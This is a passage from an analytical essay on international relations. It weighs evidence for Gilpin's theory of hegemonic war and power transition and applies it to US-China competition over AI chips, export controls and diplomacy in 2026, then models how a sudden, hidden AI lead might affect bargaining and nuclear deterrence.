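|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian wars, 1494–1517 | no | no | yes | no |
| Spain against the Dutch and English, to 1609 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Thirty Years' War, 1618–48 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Wars of Louis XIV, 1667–1713 | yes | no | from 1688 | three wars |
| Austrian Succession and Seven Years' War, 1739–63 | no | no | no | two wars |
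| French Revolution and Napoleon, 1792–1815 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| World wars, 1914–45 | yes | yes | yes | two wars |

The four lists agree only on the last two rows. Modelski leaves out the Thirty Years' War, which Gilpin considered the first hegemonic war of the modern era. A test of whether such wars come about once a century, or follow the decline of a leading state, can give a different answer for each column.

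Levy objected to identifying hegemonic wars by their results and preferred to judge them by what was at stake during the war. A decisive victory had to be a real possibility, and such a victory had to be likely to make one state dominant or overthrow the dominant one. In practice, he required that the leading power and at least half of the other great powers take part, and that there be more than 1,000 battle deaths per million Europeans. These criteria include wars that changed little in the end, such as the War of the Austrian Succession, and a fair test needs those cases.

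A related approach is to look for moments when one state overtakes another, regardless of the size of any war that follows. A. F. K. Organski, whose power transition theory closely resembles Gilpin's, did this with Jacek Kugler in *The War Ledger* (1980). In ten of the twenty pairings of leading states they studied since 1860, a challenger was overtaking a near-equal rival, and war followed in five of those ten. The other ten pairings produced no wars. Overtaking therefore looked almost necessary for war between the strongest states, but not sufficient.

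Richard Ned Lebow and Benjamin Valentino's findings in *Lost in Transition* (2009) are much less favorable to the theory. Across several centuries of great-power history, they found that changes in the leading power were rare, mostly peaceful, and seldom the result of different rates of economic growth. Wars caused such changes more often than the changes caused wars. When a rising and a dominant power did fight, neither was mainly trying to defend or revise the international order. If they are right, Gilpin has the sequence backwards. A defender of Gilpin could answer that they looked for cases where one state overtook another, while the gap between power and prestige can open long before that. This is fair, but it makes the gap harder to identify, since some state's power is always growing faster than its prestige.

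### Twelve out of sixteen

The most widely quoted figure in this debate comes from Graham Allison, who counted 16 cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and found that 12 ended in war. An earlier version of his count had 11 wars in 15 cases.

Critics, including the political scientist Steve Chan in *Thucydides's Trap?* (2020), have objected to Allison's choice of cases. He includes Japan against the United States in 1941, when Japan had about a sixth of America's industrial potential and was in no position to displace it. He also includes reunified Germany's growing influence in Europe since the 1990s, which hardly anyone expected to lead to war with Britain and France. Several of the wars he counts, such as the Crimean and Franco-Prussian ones, are not on any of the lists of great wars above. Allison replies that he tried to include every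 case of a major ruling power facing a rising one, not a sample. But deciding which powers count as rising still takes judgment, and rivalries that ended in war are easier to notice.

Even if the cases are right, 16 cases, 12 of which ended in war, are a small sample. If they were independent, the true rate of war could plausibly lie anywhere between about 48 and 93 per cent, but they are not, because Britain, France and Germany appear repeatedly. The count also has no comparison group. Great powers were at war with one another in most years of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, so a high rate of war between rising and ruling powers in that era may only reflect how common war was. Neither of Allison's two cases that began after 1945 led to war.

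### Why a rising power might be content

These counts assume that a rising power wants to change the order. Schweller finds this odd, because a rising state is by definition doing better than others under the current rules. Going to war would risk everything it has gained, and it would then have to pay to build and run an untested order. Psychologists have found that people tend to avoid risks when they are ahead and take them when they are losing.

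Higher standing also brings expenses, because other countries expect a leading state to pay for solving common problems. Schweller thinks Gilpin's theory wrongly ignores these expenses. His example is the United States between the world wars, which could have had a higher rank but did not want to pay for it. He adds that most rising powers are strong in some respects and weak in others, and that rapid growth causes so much upheaval at home that their leaders have little attention left for redesigning the world.

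His most useful point is about when the gap becomes dangerous. Formal models suggest that a state making steady gains will tolerate too little recognition because it can expect more later, but will demand it when it senses that its growth is about to end. A wide gap would then be fairly safe while it was widening and dangerous once it stopped. Choi's results on decline and the laboratory experiment both fit this. It would also help explain why simple measures of the gap predict so poorly, since they treat growing and stalled states alike.

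Schweller also separates states that want a better place in the order from those that want to destroy it. A government can satisfy the first kind with votes, territory or a sphere of influence, as Britain did with the United States, but nothing short of surrender will satisfy the second. In his view the powers fought over position in 1914 and over the whole organisation of the world in 1939. The distinction is sensible, but it is much easier to draw in hindsight. Schweller also thought, writing in 2015, that powerful states had largely stopped expecting to settle their differences by force. That is harder to believe since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

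### A theory that does not predict

Gilpin had already conceded much of this in 1988, when he called his theory "limited and incomplete" and said that it could not forecast when a hegemonic war would occur. He compared it to the theory of evolution, which in his view also explains what has happened without making testable predictions. But biologists do make testable predictions from evolution. Palaeontologists looking for a fossil intermediate between fish and land animals chose to search in the Canadian Arctic because the rocks there were the right age, and they found one in 2004.

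Elsewhere in the same essay, he made a better comparison, likening Thucydides' method to that of the Greek physician Hippocrates, who studied the course of a disease from its symptoms to recovery or death. But a doctor can test a prognosis by recording what happened to every patient with the symptoms, including those who recovered. A list of hegemonic wars is more like a list of the patients who died, because it omits the cases where a mismatch between power and prestige didn't lead to war.

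Defenders can also cite Gilpin's remark that the structure of the system is a necessary but not a sufficient cause of hegemonic war. In principle, a single hegemonic war that broke out while power and standing matched would refute this claim. But among six or seven great powers, there is nearly always a pair whose power and standing do not match, so the claim is almost impossible to refute.

Others defend the theory by improving it. Levy points out that Organski also thought dissatisfaction was necessary for war, but that his followers had so much trouble measuring it that they mostly wrote about shifts in power. Levy and Andrew Greve put status back into the theory and applied it to Japan's attack on China in 1894. They found that it fit well, though Japan fought China mainly to win recognition from the European powers. The review essay *The Status of Status in World Politics* describes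 two books that make similar arguments more generally. Steven Ward considers status the most compelling explanation of why rising powers try to overturn an order, and Michelle Murray blames the refusal to recognise their claims. In *Between dominance and decline* (2013), Tudor Onea argues that dominant powers resist newcomers because they fear losing first place.

Such arguments depend on reading leaders' motives from their words, and Levy shows how uncertain that is. On 24 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned that if Russia abandoned Serbia it would "have to take second place among the Powers". Renshon takes this as evidence that the crisis was mostly about status. Levy and William Mulligan think the minister feared for the balance of power and for Russia's reputation for standing firm, and note that he said little about honour in his report to the tsar the next day. Both readings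 are plausible, and Gilpin's definition of prestige would cover Levy and Mulligan's better than Renshon's.

Wohlforth defended the theory in *Unipolarity, Status Competition, and Great Power War* (2009), arguing that states compete hardest for rank when the ranking is unclear. If one state leads in everything, the others gain little by disputing it. But if several are roughly equal, or if one is strongest on land and another at sea, each can stress what it does best and persuade itself that it deserves to come first. Minor quarrels then become tests of standing. Wohlforth concluded that the clear American lead after the Cold War made great-power war less likely. This contradicts the old idea that an even balance of power keeps the peace, but it agrees with Gilpin, who described a stable system as one with "an unequivocal hierarchy of power".

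There is some statistical support for this. Emilie Hafner-Burton and Alexander Montgomery's *Power positions* (2006) measured prestige by states' shared memberships in international organisations between 1885 and 1992, and found less conflict where the differences in prestige were large. Shared memberships are a different measure from embassies, though no closer to a reputation for power.

However, a ranking can be clear even when the gap between power and prestige is wide. In 1900, for example, most people could agree that Britain came first in the world and still think that Germany's strength entitled it to more. Wohlforth's argument gives less reason than Gilpin's to worry about such a gap. Beaumont (2020) adds that people seldom agree on where states rank even within a single field of policy. If rankings are always unclear to some degree, testing Wohlforth's claim requires a measure of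 how unclear they were before each war and during each long peace. The peace among the great powers since 1991 fits his argument and the argument about nuclear weapons equally well.

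## The United States and China in the AI competition

Wohlforth expected states to compete hardest for rank when each is strongest at something different. The United States and China are roughly in that position at the end of 2026. The United States has far more advanced chips and the best AI models, while China has more electricity and more factories. Nobody knows how their rivalry will end, so the answer here to the last of the five questions is provisional.

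### Chips and electricity

Companies need computing capacity, or compute, to train AI models and to run them for customers. The research group Epoch AI has compared one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to identify the cooling units on the roofs. They worked out how much heat these units could remove, and from that how much power the computers inside could draw. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips the buildings held.

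Cottier and Bye estimated that Horinger has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model. Together these match about 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit, which gives Horinger about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity. The estimate is less exact than British and German officers' counts of each other's dreadnoughts, since the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. But even the highest figure would give Horinger only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity, and Cottier and Bye found just two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

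A country can spread its compute over many smaller sites, so national totals matter more than the size of any one site. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of more than 500 machines, found about three-quarters of their combined performance in the United States and 15 per cent in China. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei's shortage of high-speed memory to ease by 2028, but by then its weaker chips will hold it back more. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply that year, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much compute as Nvidia.

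The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* implies a much wider gap. It finds that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia. Outsiders have trouble counting Chinese chips, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, but all these estimates put the United States far ahead.

China's advantage is in electricity. Gao Zhikai, a Chinese commentator and vice-president of a Beijing think tank, told the Chinese news site ifeng (2026) that China generates 2.5 times as much as the United States. He also expects China to make all the chips it needs within a few years, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch's forecasts. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run some popular models. But Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip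 rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it can't make enough even for Chinese customers.

### Models, and who uses them

In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked models from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in its top three places. These companies are an unusual source of national power because the state does not own them and did not provide most of their funding. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* reports that the American government invested $3.3 billion in non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment exceeded $109 billion in 2024. It is unclear how much of the companies' strength a government could use in a crisis.

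Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The Record reported in November 2026 that the Republican chairs of two House committees had found American firms adopting these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and capable. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs called this a security risk and wanted to keep the models out of federal contract work.

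In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that adopting technologies with uses throughout the economy, such as electricity and computers, matters more than inventing them. These technologies raise productivity only after ordinary firms have spent decades learning to use them, so the country that spreads them most widely gains the most. That country needs close links between its universities and its industries, and it needs a large supply of competent engineers more than it needs a few brilliant ones. For these technologies, Ding rejects the usual account that a country rises by dominating a few new industries early and collecting the profits.

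Before 1914, Germany led the world in chemicals, but American firms spread machine tools and standardised parts through many industries at once. Ding thinks this is how the United States overtook Britain. Another of his cases is Japan, which dominated consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s. Many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States, but American firms made much wider use of computers, and Japan fell back. Ding has also argued that China is worse at spreading technology than at inventing it, so people who judge it by its inventions overrate it.

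If Ding is right, the House chairs have overlooked a benefit of using Chinese models. An American firm that runs one becomes more productive, and this adds to American power whoever made the model. The dependence that worries the chairs is real too, but a firm that has downloaded a model can keep running it even if relations with China break down.

Adoption favours China less clearly than people sometimes suppose. Sebastian Mallaby, on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *The AI Trilemma*, also thinks the race may depend on who puts AI to work across the economy. But running AI for a whole economy takes chips as well as electricity, and Huawei's supply problem limits adoption as much as it limits the training of new models.

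AI may spread faster than the technologies Ding studied, which needed new factories and new wiring. AI is software, and it can help firms install it. If it spreads in five years rather than forty, rivals will have less time to overtake the country that invents it first, and invention will matter more than it did in Ding's cases.

### Export controls

Since October 2022 the American government has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the latest rule, describes restrictions that have tightened over a long period, with many reversals. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted all countries into tiers for buying chips. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the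 rule.

After a summit with Xi Jinping later that year, President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip. His government began considering applications case by case in January 2026. In July, Li (2026) found in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that more buyers had been licensed but hardly any chips had been delivered, and that both governments were scrutinising the trade.

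Nvidia's sales to China of licensed products from the H200 family then jumped to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If each chip cost $30,000, that would be about 80,000 chips, with roughly as much compute as Huawei has at Horinger. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive announced, without giving a reason, that the company had stopped shipping the products.

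In the same week the government also restricted Chinese companies' access to American chips in other countries. These companies could not buy the best chips, but they could rent time on them abroad. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, describes Chinese firms using a Singapore company's data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Under the new rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, less than 1 per cent of Horinger. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too.

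This policy resembles preventive war in purpose, though not in means. In the earlier four-period example, the dominant power would have no reason to attack if it could hold its rival's later chance of winning at 0.6 instead of 0.8. Controls that slow a rival's growth can therefore make the dominant power less likely to attack preventively. But controls that cause a rival to fall behind may give it a reason to fight while it still can.

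*China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million of the disputed H200 chips would give China more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. If that is right, officials in Washington can do more than Huawei to change how much computing power China has in the next few years.

### Votes and signatures

China's rank in older institutions has changed slowly. It produces about 17 per cent of the world's output at market exchange rates but still has about 6 per cent of the votes in the International Monetary Fund. Japan has slightly more votes, though its economy is less than a quarter the size of China's. In 2023 the fund's members agreed to raise everybody's contribution in proportion, which left the shares unchanged.

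The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes, enough to block any decision that needs an 85 per cent majority. It produces about 26 per cent of the world's output, so by this measure both countries have fewer votes than their economies would justify, but the American shortfall is proportionally much smaller. In the United Nations Security Council, by contrast, China has had a permanent seat and a veto since 1945, though the government in Taiwan held them until 1971.

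AI has no comparable institution, and the agreements that exist are weak. In February 2025 China signed a declaration at an AI summit in Paris that the United States and Britain refused to sign. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, but neither the United States nor China did. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised to have models tested externally "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines.

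Gilpin thought that strong states write the rules, so he would have expected little from a document that the two strongest ignored. He would have found it harder to explain why OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft joined when their own government did not. On AI, these companies' promises may matter more than Canada's. In June 2026, Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw little sign of an arms control agreement between Washington and Beijing, and described the races between the two countries and among companies as barely controlled.

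### Which way does the gap run?

Measured by the size of its economy, China has more power than prestige. Its economy is larger than America's when adjusted for domestic prices, but its share of IMF votes would suit a much smaller one. On this reading, China is in the position Germany was in before 1914. Wang (2026) argues in *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap* that much of China's rise has already happened, and that the hard part is for each government to accommodate the other's ambitions.

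The comparison with Germany also shows the limits of this reading. China already has prestige in Gilpin's sense. The American government would not restrict chips in Malaysia to keep them from Chinese firms if it underrated China. Like Germany, China falls short in its share of influence over the rules, although it has a veto in the Security Council and Germany never had one in any comparable body.

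AI could instead enlarge the American lead and make the old ranking match actual power better than it does now. Organski's power transition theory, a close relative of Gilpin's theory, treats a country's power as the product of its population, its economy and its government's ability to mobilise both. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026), a preprint posted by the American Political Science Association in August, argues that AI affects those inputs, so scholars should not treat it as just another weapon or industry. The argument is conceptual and the preprint does not test it, but it focuses on whether AI changes how fast each country grows, which is a better question than who has the best model.

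Small changes in growth rates have a large effect on when, or whether, China's economy would catch up with America's. It is now a little under two-thirds the size of America's at market exchange rates. If it grew by 4.5 per cent a year and America's by 2 per cent, with exchange rates and relative prices unchanged, it would catch up in about 18 years. If AI raised American growth to 3.5 per cent and left Chinese growth alone, catching up would take about 46 years. If AI raised American growth to 4.5 per cent, China would never catch up. If AI raised growth in both countries by the same amount, the original 18-year estimate would hardly change.

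A larger American lead would not necessarily be safer. The political scientist Charles Doran argues in his power cycle theory that a rising state puts off claiming a larger role while it expects to keep rising, and that the danger comes when its expected growth declines. A sudden American lead could also give other governments a reason to act before that lead was complete.

The dominant power may also be the one changing the rules, a possibility that Gilpin's cycle does not really account for. The United States built an order around open trade, and it now decides which companies a data centre in Malaysia may serve. China's president, meanwhile, calls on the great powers to "steadfastly safeguard" the postwar order. Athens was in a similar position in 432 BC, when it was a rising power content with the existing treaty.

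China supports the old order selectively. It rejected an international tribunal's ruling on the South China Sea in 2016, and the parts of the order it praises most include its own veto in the UN Security Council. The United States is still the strongest state, but it has to bargain over the rules rather than change them as it likes. *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, in the political scientist Henry Farrell's newsletter Programmable Mutter, describes the US government reducing its economic threats to persuade rivals not to cripple vital parts of the American economy.

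There is much better evidence that the United States leads in AI compute than that AI has changed either country's growth. For now, then, the pre-AI economic gap remains, and AI has given the United States a new way to limit it.

### Empires and their bills

Niall Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, examined the cost of the competition in a Foreign Affairs essay published on 20 October 2026. According to a Chinese translation on the site Huxiu (2026), they argue that China and the United States have each built a new kind of empire based on control of chips, models, data centres and capital. Other countries depend on one or the other for advanced AI, which gives the two governments influence without alliances or coercion.

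The United States has the best chips and models but an ageing grid and too few minerals, while China has electricity and factories but lacks the most advanced chips. The essay argues that empires rarely fall to challengers alone and more often exhaust themselves paying for what they have. It holds that a great power can manage only two of three things: leadership in technology, commitments around the world, and generous welfare at home. It notes that American interest payments in 2024, about $881 billion, exceeded the defence budget of about $874 billion.

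The essay applies Gilpin's argument about the rising cost of dominance to AI. Gilpin applied it to the United States in 1981, ten years before the Soviet Union, its main rival, collapsed. The essay is more careful in one respect, because it applies the argument to both the United States and China. China pays for its AI through state banks and debt, and it also has an ageing population to support.

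Watt, an economist commenting on the essay, objects to its treatment of debt. A government that borrows in its own currency can always pay its creditors, so he thinks American debt calls for corrective policy but is not a crushing burden. He wants to separate real resources from financial claims. That seems right, but it shifts the problem from debt to real resources. Electricians, power stations and engineers used for AI data centres are not available for other uses, however the government finances the centres.

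The essay's reception also bears on prestige. The Chinese translators introduced it with a warning that calling China an empire reflects Western bias. InoSMI, a Russian state-owned site, published a translation in December as *Гегемония в кредит* (2026), or "Hegemony on Credit". Its subtitle was about America overstraining itself, although the essay is about two overstretched empires.

### Xi and the "Thucydides Trap"

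Xi raised Allison's "Thucydides trap" with Trump three times in 2026. When Trump visited Beijing in May, Xi wondered whether the two countries could overcome the trap, according to *Xi Warns Trump of ‘Thucydides’ Trap’* (de Guzman, 2026). At the White House in September, Xi said that they could, and that China's "great rejuvenation" and making America great again could go hand in hand. On 19 November, he hosted Trump and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen and told them that the trap was "by no means a destiny", according to Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026).

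The phrase sounds like an appeal for peace, but it also implies a ranking. Anyone who applies it to the United States and China assumes that China is already close enough to the top to threaten the leader. The phrase also suggests that the danger lies in the leading power's fear. In the usual version of the story, Athens grows and Sparta is afraid, so the remedy is for Sparta to calm down.

In Shenzhen, Xi also described the three countries as the main victors of the Second World War, with special responsibilities. He was appealing to the ranking that the last hegemonic war produced. That ranking suits Russia, whose economy would not earn it a place in such a meeting, and it gives China first rank regardless of how many chips Huawei can make.

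In the Chinese accounts, Trump avoided discussing rank in his replies. At the three-way summit he spoke of the special responsibility of nuclear powers. In his separate meeting with Xi, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), he said both sides should keep up the good momentum and that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence", wording that earlier presidents also used. Chinese state media choose what to report, so these accounts are better evidence of how Beijing wants the relationship to look than of what Trump thinks.

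His officials were less reserved about rank. The Bureau of Industry and Security called the United States "the global leader" in AI when it announced the new chip rule (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Gao Zhikai told ifeng that China was at least America's equal in AI and would probably take the lead. Compute figures support the American claim, but Gao was also counting electricity, data and engineers.

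Gao also thinks Allison's theory is harmful. If Americans believe war is coming and China is getting stronger, they will conclude that they should fight sooner, which is the logic of preventive war. He denies that the trap applies to nuclear powers. But his conditions for peace come from Hawtrey. China must be strong, its army must be unbeatable, and the United States must clearly recognise both.

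Two weeks earlier, an American institute, IGCC, published nearly the same advice for the United States. In *The Shadow of the Thucydides Trap after China's Fifth Plenum*, James Lee argues that Sparta failed because it let Athens acquire everything it needed to keep rivals out of the Aegean. He concludes that the United States should keep investing in weapons and alliances that would make a war too damaging for Beijing. Both men want to deter a war and may be right that weakness is dangerous. But each side will see the other's preparations as the growth in power it has to fear, and neither author explains how to prevent that.

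### Who has moved

The United States moved first on chips, and China has pushed back through trade. In October 2025 China announced sweeping restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The two governments agreed on a truce within weeks, and Trump later offered China H200 chips. This sequence fits Carr's account, since the concession came after pressure. But Reuters also mentions months of lobbying by Nvidia, which stood to gain from the sales.

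The most likely place for a war is Taiwan, which China claims and where the company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt consider TSMC still irreplaceable and the danger of conflict unresolved. Lee notes that American and Chinese planners still use 2027 as a marker for military readiness. He also reports that China's leaders purged a number of senior officials in October, more than half of them top military officers, and that analysts thought this made an attack less likely in the near term. Gilpin's theory largely leaves out events like this purge, which don't change any country's share of world output but may affect the timing of a war more than growth rates do.

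None of this has closed the gap so far. China's votes in the IMF have not changed, its access to chips has widened and narrowed again within a year, and neither country has accepted common rules for AI. At Shenzhen the two governments agreed to draw up an action plan for what Xi calls a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", and he proposed closer contact on keeping AI under human control. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who considered the détente fragile, partly because of the new chip rule, which took effect on the day of the meeting. The rule gives data centres that already serve Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a licence, so they will find out in February 2027 how strictly Washington means to apply it.

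## If one state gained a sudden lead through AI

Germany took about thirty years to overtake British industry, and China has been catching up with the American economy for longer than that. Several writers think AI could shift power within a few years or even months. Nobody has seen such a shift, so the evidence consists of arguments, simple models and comparisons with older technologies. The hypothetical case here starts from conditions in late 2026, when the United States leads China in chips and models and no treaty limits the AI that either country may build.

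Much of this literature is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as capable people. Superintelligence would do that work far better than anyone.

### How AI could open the gap quickly

An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe a loop in which AI helps people design better algorithms, chips and chip factories, and the improved AI then helps with the next round. They think coding agents' large role in AI engineering today may be an early stage of this loop. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. More than half of the respondents gave at least even odds that, once AI outperformed people at most tasks, technological progress would become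 more than ten times faster within five years.

A small technological lag would matter much more if AI sped up progress. If progress became ten times faster, a country six months behind would be as far behind as one that trailed by five years at the earlier pace. Sceptics answer that new designs still have to go through procurement and production. Even if an AI system could design a better drone in an afternoon, factories would still have to build ten thousand of them.

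Tom Davidson describes an economic route to dominance in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He leaves aside whether other countries would use force to stop it. Two countries that grow by the same percentage every year keep the same relative size. After AGI, Davidson argues, a country could turn its output into more labour, in the form of software and robots, and this labour would produce more output. Larger economies would then grow faster than smaller ones. In his simplest model, each country's output follows this equation:

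Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is initial output, t is the number of years and k is a constant. Suppose one economy starts at 60 and another at 40, and k is 0.001. The first initially grows by 6 per cent a year and the second by 4 per cent. After 15 years the first has reached 60 / 0.1 = 600 and the second 40 / 0.4 = 100, so the leader's share of their combined output has risen from 60 to 86 per cent. Eighteen months later it is 98 per cent. Two months after that, the equation gives the leader infinite output, so it can describe only a limited phase of growth.

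Davidson raises several objections himself. One is that countries that trade with one another grow together, so a country with a quarter of the world's output, like the United States, could not leave behind a bloc with the other three-quarters unless it first gained more than half. He thinks AI might take the United States that far, because Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. He presumably means an eightfold rise relative to the rest of the world's output, since eight times a quarter would exceed the world total. Another objection is that no country makes everything it needs, but he thinks a government might accept a temporary loss of output in return for lasting dominance.

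Davidson considers copying a more serious obstacle, because other countries can imitate technologies that the leader has to discover. American AI systems would probably also instruct workers in existing German factories, so many of the new robots would be in Germany. He concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading, which its own companies would resist. He thinks the most likely version is that the United States and its allies, which already produce more than half of world output, extend today's export controls and outgrow authoritarian countries as a bloc. He is tentative about these conclusions, and notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

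A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* disputes the point about copying, arguing that once AI systems do the research, no human employees will know the important secrets, so spies will have nobody to recruit. The commenter thinks even a small nation with a long enough head start could then outgrow everyone, unless others attacked it or cut off its trade.

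In Gilpin's cycle, dominant powers decline partly because latecomers copy them. This cause of decline would disappear if the largest economy grew fastest and its government could prevent copying. An American lead would therefore create an unusual mismatch, in which the dominant power had outgrown the order it built. A Chinese lead would create the more familiar mismatch, in which a rising power is subject to rules that others made.

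### A lead that outsiders cannot measure

Before 1914 Britain and Germany could count each other's battleships. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI in this way, and that tests of what models can do are often inaccurate. Analysts can estimate how many chips a rival has from satellite images, but the images don't show its algorithms, and better algorithms make the same chips more useful. A company may also keep its best model for internal use, so outsiders have to judge the company by the weaker models it sells.

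Even the leading state's own government might be surprised. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked American senators what the government would do if an AI company announced that its next model could replace a million programmers as good as the top 1 per cent. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, Jacob Stokes acknowledges that AGI might not arrive at a single, observable moment.

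Prestige can also exceed power. Companies have commercial reasons to exaggerate what their models can do, and foreign governments may assume that a company's achievements belong to the state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on Chinese military writers' response to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The writers treated it as an extension of American state power, although DeepMind was a company based in London.

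The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks such uncertainty is the main danger. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), she argues that a faster and more open race might be safer because it would shorten the period of uncertainty. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, replies in the same volume that speed makes companies and governments cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on the race being both fast and open, but a government that feared losing would have good reason to hide its progress.

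The earlier bargaining model shows what hidden AI progress could do. In that model, *p* is the rising power's real chance of winning a war, *r* is its opponent's estimate of that chance, and *q* is the rising power's share of the disputed benefits. Here the rising power is whichever state gains the AI lead, even if it already ranked first. Suppose *p*, *r* and *q* all start at 0.5 and war would cost each side 0.1. A company in one state then builds an AI model that can break into the other's military networks, which raises *p* to 0.8. Nobody abroad knows, so *r* stays at 0.5.

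The leader now expects 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from a war, so it will not accept less in peace. Its rival expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and will concede no more than 0.6, so no division satisfies both. In the earlier example, where prestige lagged, a deal remained possible because the dominant power was wrong by only 0.15. This time the error is 0.3, more than the 0.2 that war would destroy. A slow shift would be less likely to produce such a large error, because the rival would have years to notice the change.

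The leader could try to prove its strength. If *r* rose to 0.8, the rival would concede up to 0.9, and both states would accept any share between 0.7 and 0.9. But a convincing demonstration might show the rival which weaknesses to repair, and *p* would fall again, so a lead that depends on secrecy is hard to use in bargaining.

Suppose instead that the AI model disappoints. The leader's chance of winning stays at 0.5, but its rival believes it will soon reach 0.8. These are the same odds as in the earlier four-period example, where the state that expected to lose ground did better by attacking immediately. Here, the rival would start a war to prevent a shift in power that was never going to happen.

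These results assume that the losses from war are small. If losses are set to 3, the value used earlier for nuclear war, neither side would choose to fight in any of these situations. The risk of war therefore depends heavily on whether nuclear deterrence would survive.

### Fearon's case for nuclear deterrence

Fearon's 1995 article showed how an expected shift in power can cause a preventive war. In his chapter of the Kreps and colleagues volume, he argues that AGI would not cause such a shift in the nuclear balance, because it could not give a government a reliable means of destroying a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in one strike, or a perfect defence against the weapons that survived. Nobody could test such an attack under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, act unpredictably, disconnect important systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver its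 weapons. Even a state with an enormous economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon worries more that AGI would help small groups build weapons of mass destruction or turn a society against itself.

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the history of war. Competent opponents avoid being predictable, so even a perfect strategist would lose a good part of the time. Every innovation also prompts a response, as in Ukraine, where both sides have countered drones with jamming and simple nets. He thinks AGI would widen the gap between modern and backward armies, but give its first owner a smaller advantage over another modern army than people expect.

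Rendall and colleagues think Fearon dismisses superintelligence too easily when he asks how anyone can define something people cannot yet conceive of. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, but biological weapons turned out to be possible. They suggest that people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

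This is a good reason not to be certain, but it doesn't show that a disarming strike would work. A president would still have to risk losing cities by relying on an untested plan, perhaps on the advice of an AI system whose reasoning nobody could check. That risk might deter even a leader who thought the plan would probably succeed.

The other reply is that fear could lead a state to attack. Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organisation, writes in the same volume as Fearon that a government might attack because it believed a rival was about to gain a first-strike capability, even if that capability was impossible. Governments can also be expected to take serious risks to preserve a deterrent that they think AGI threatens, according to a commentary from LawAI. But a state that fears it will soon lose its deterrent still faces its rival's. It therefore seems more likely to build more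 missiles, keep them on higher alert or try sabotage than to start an open war. These steps could still make a later crisis much more dangerous.

### Would the state that was falling behind attack?

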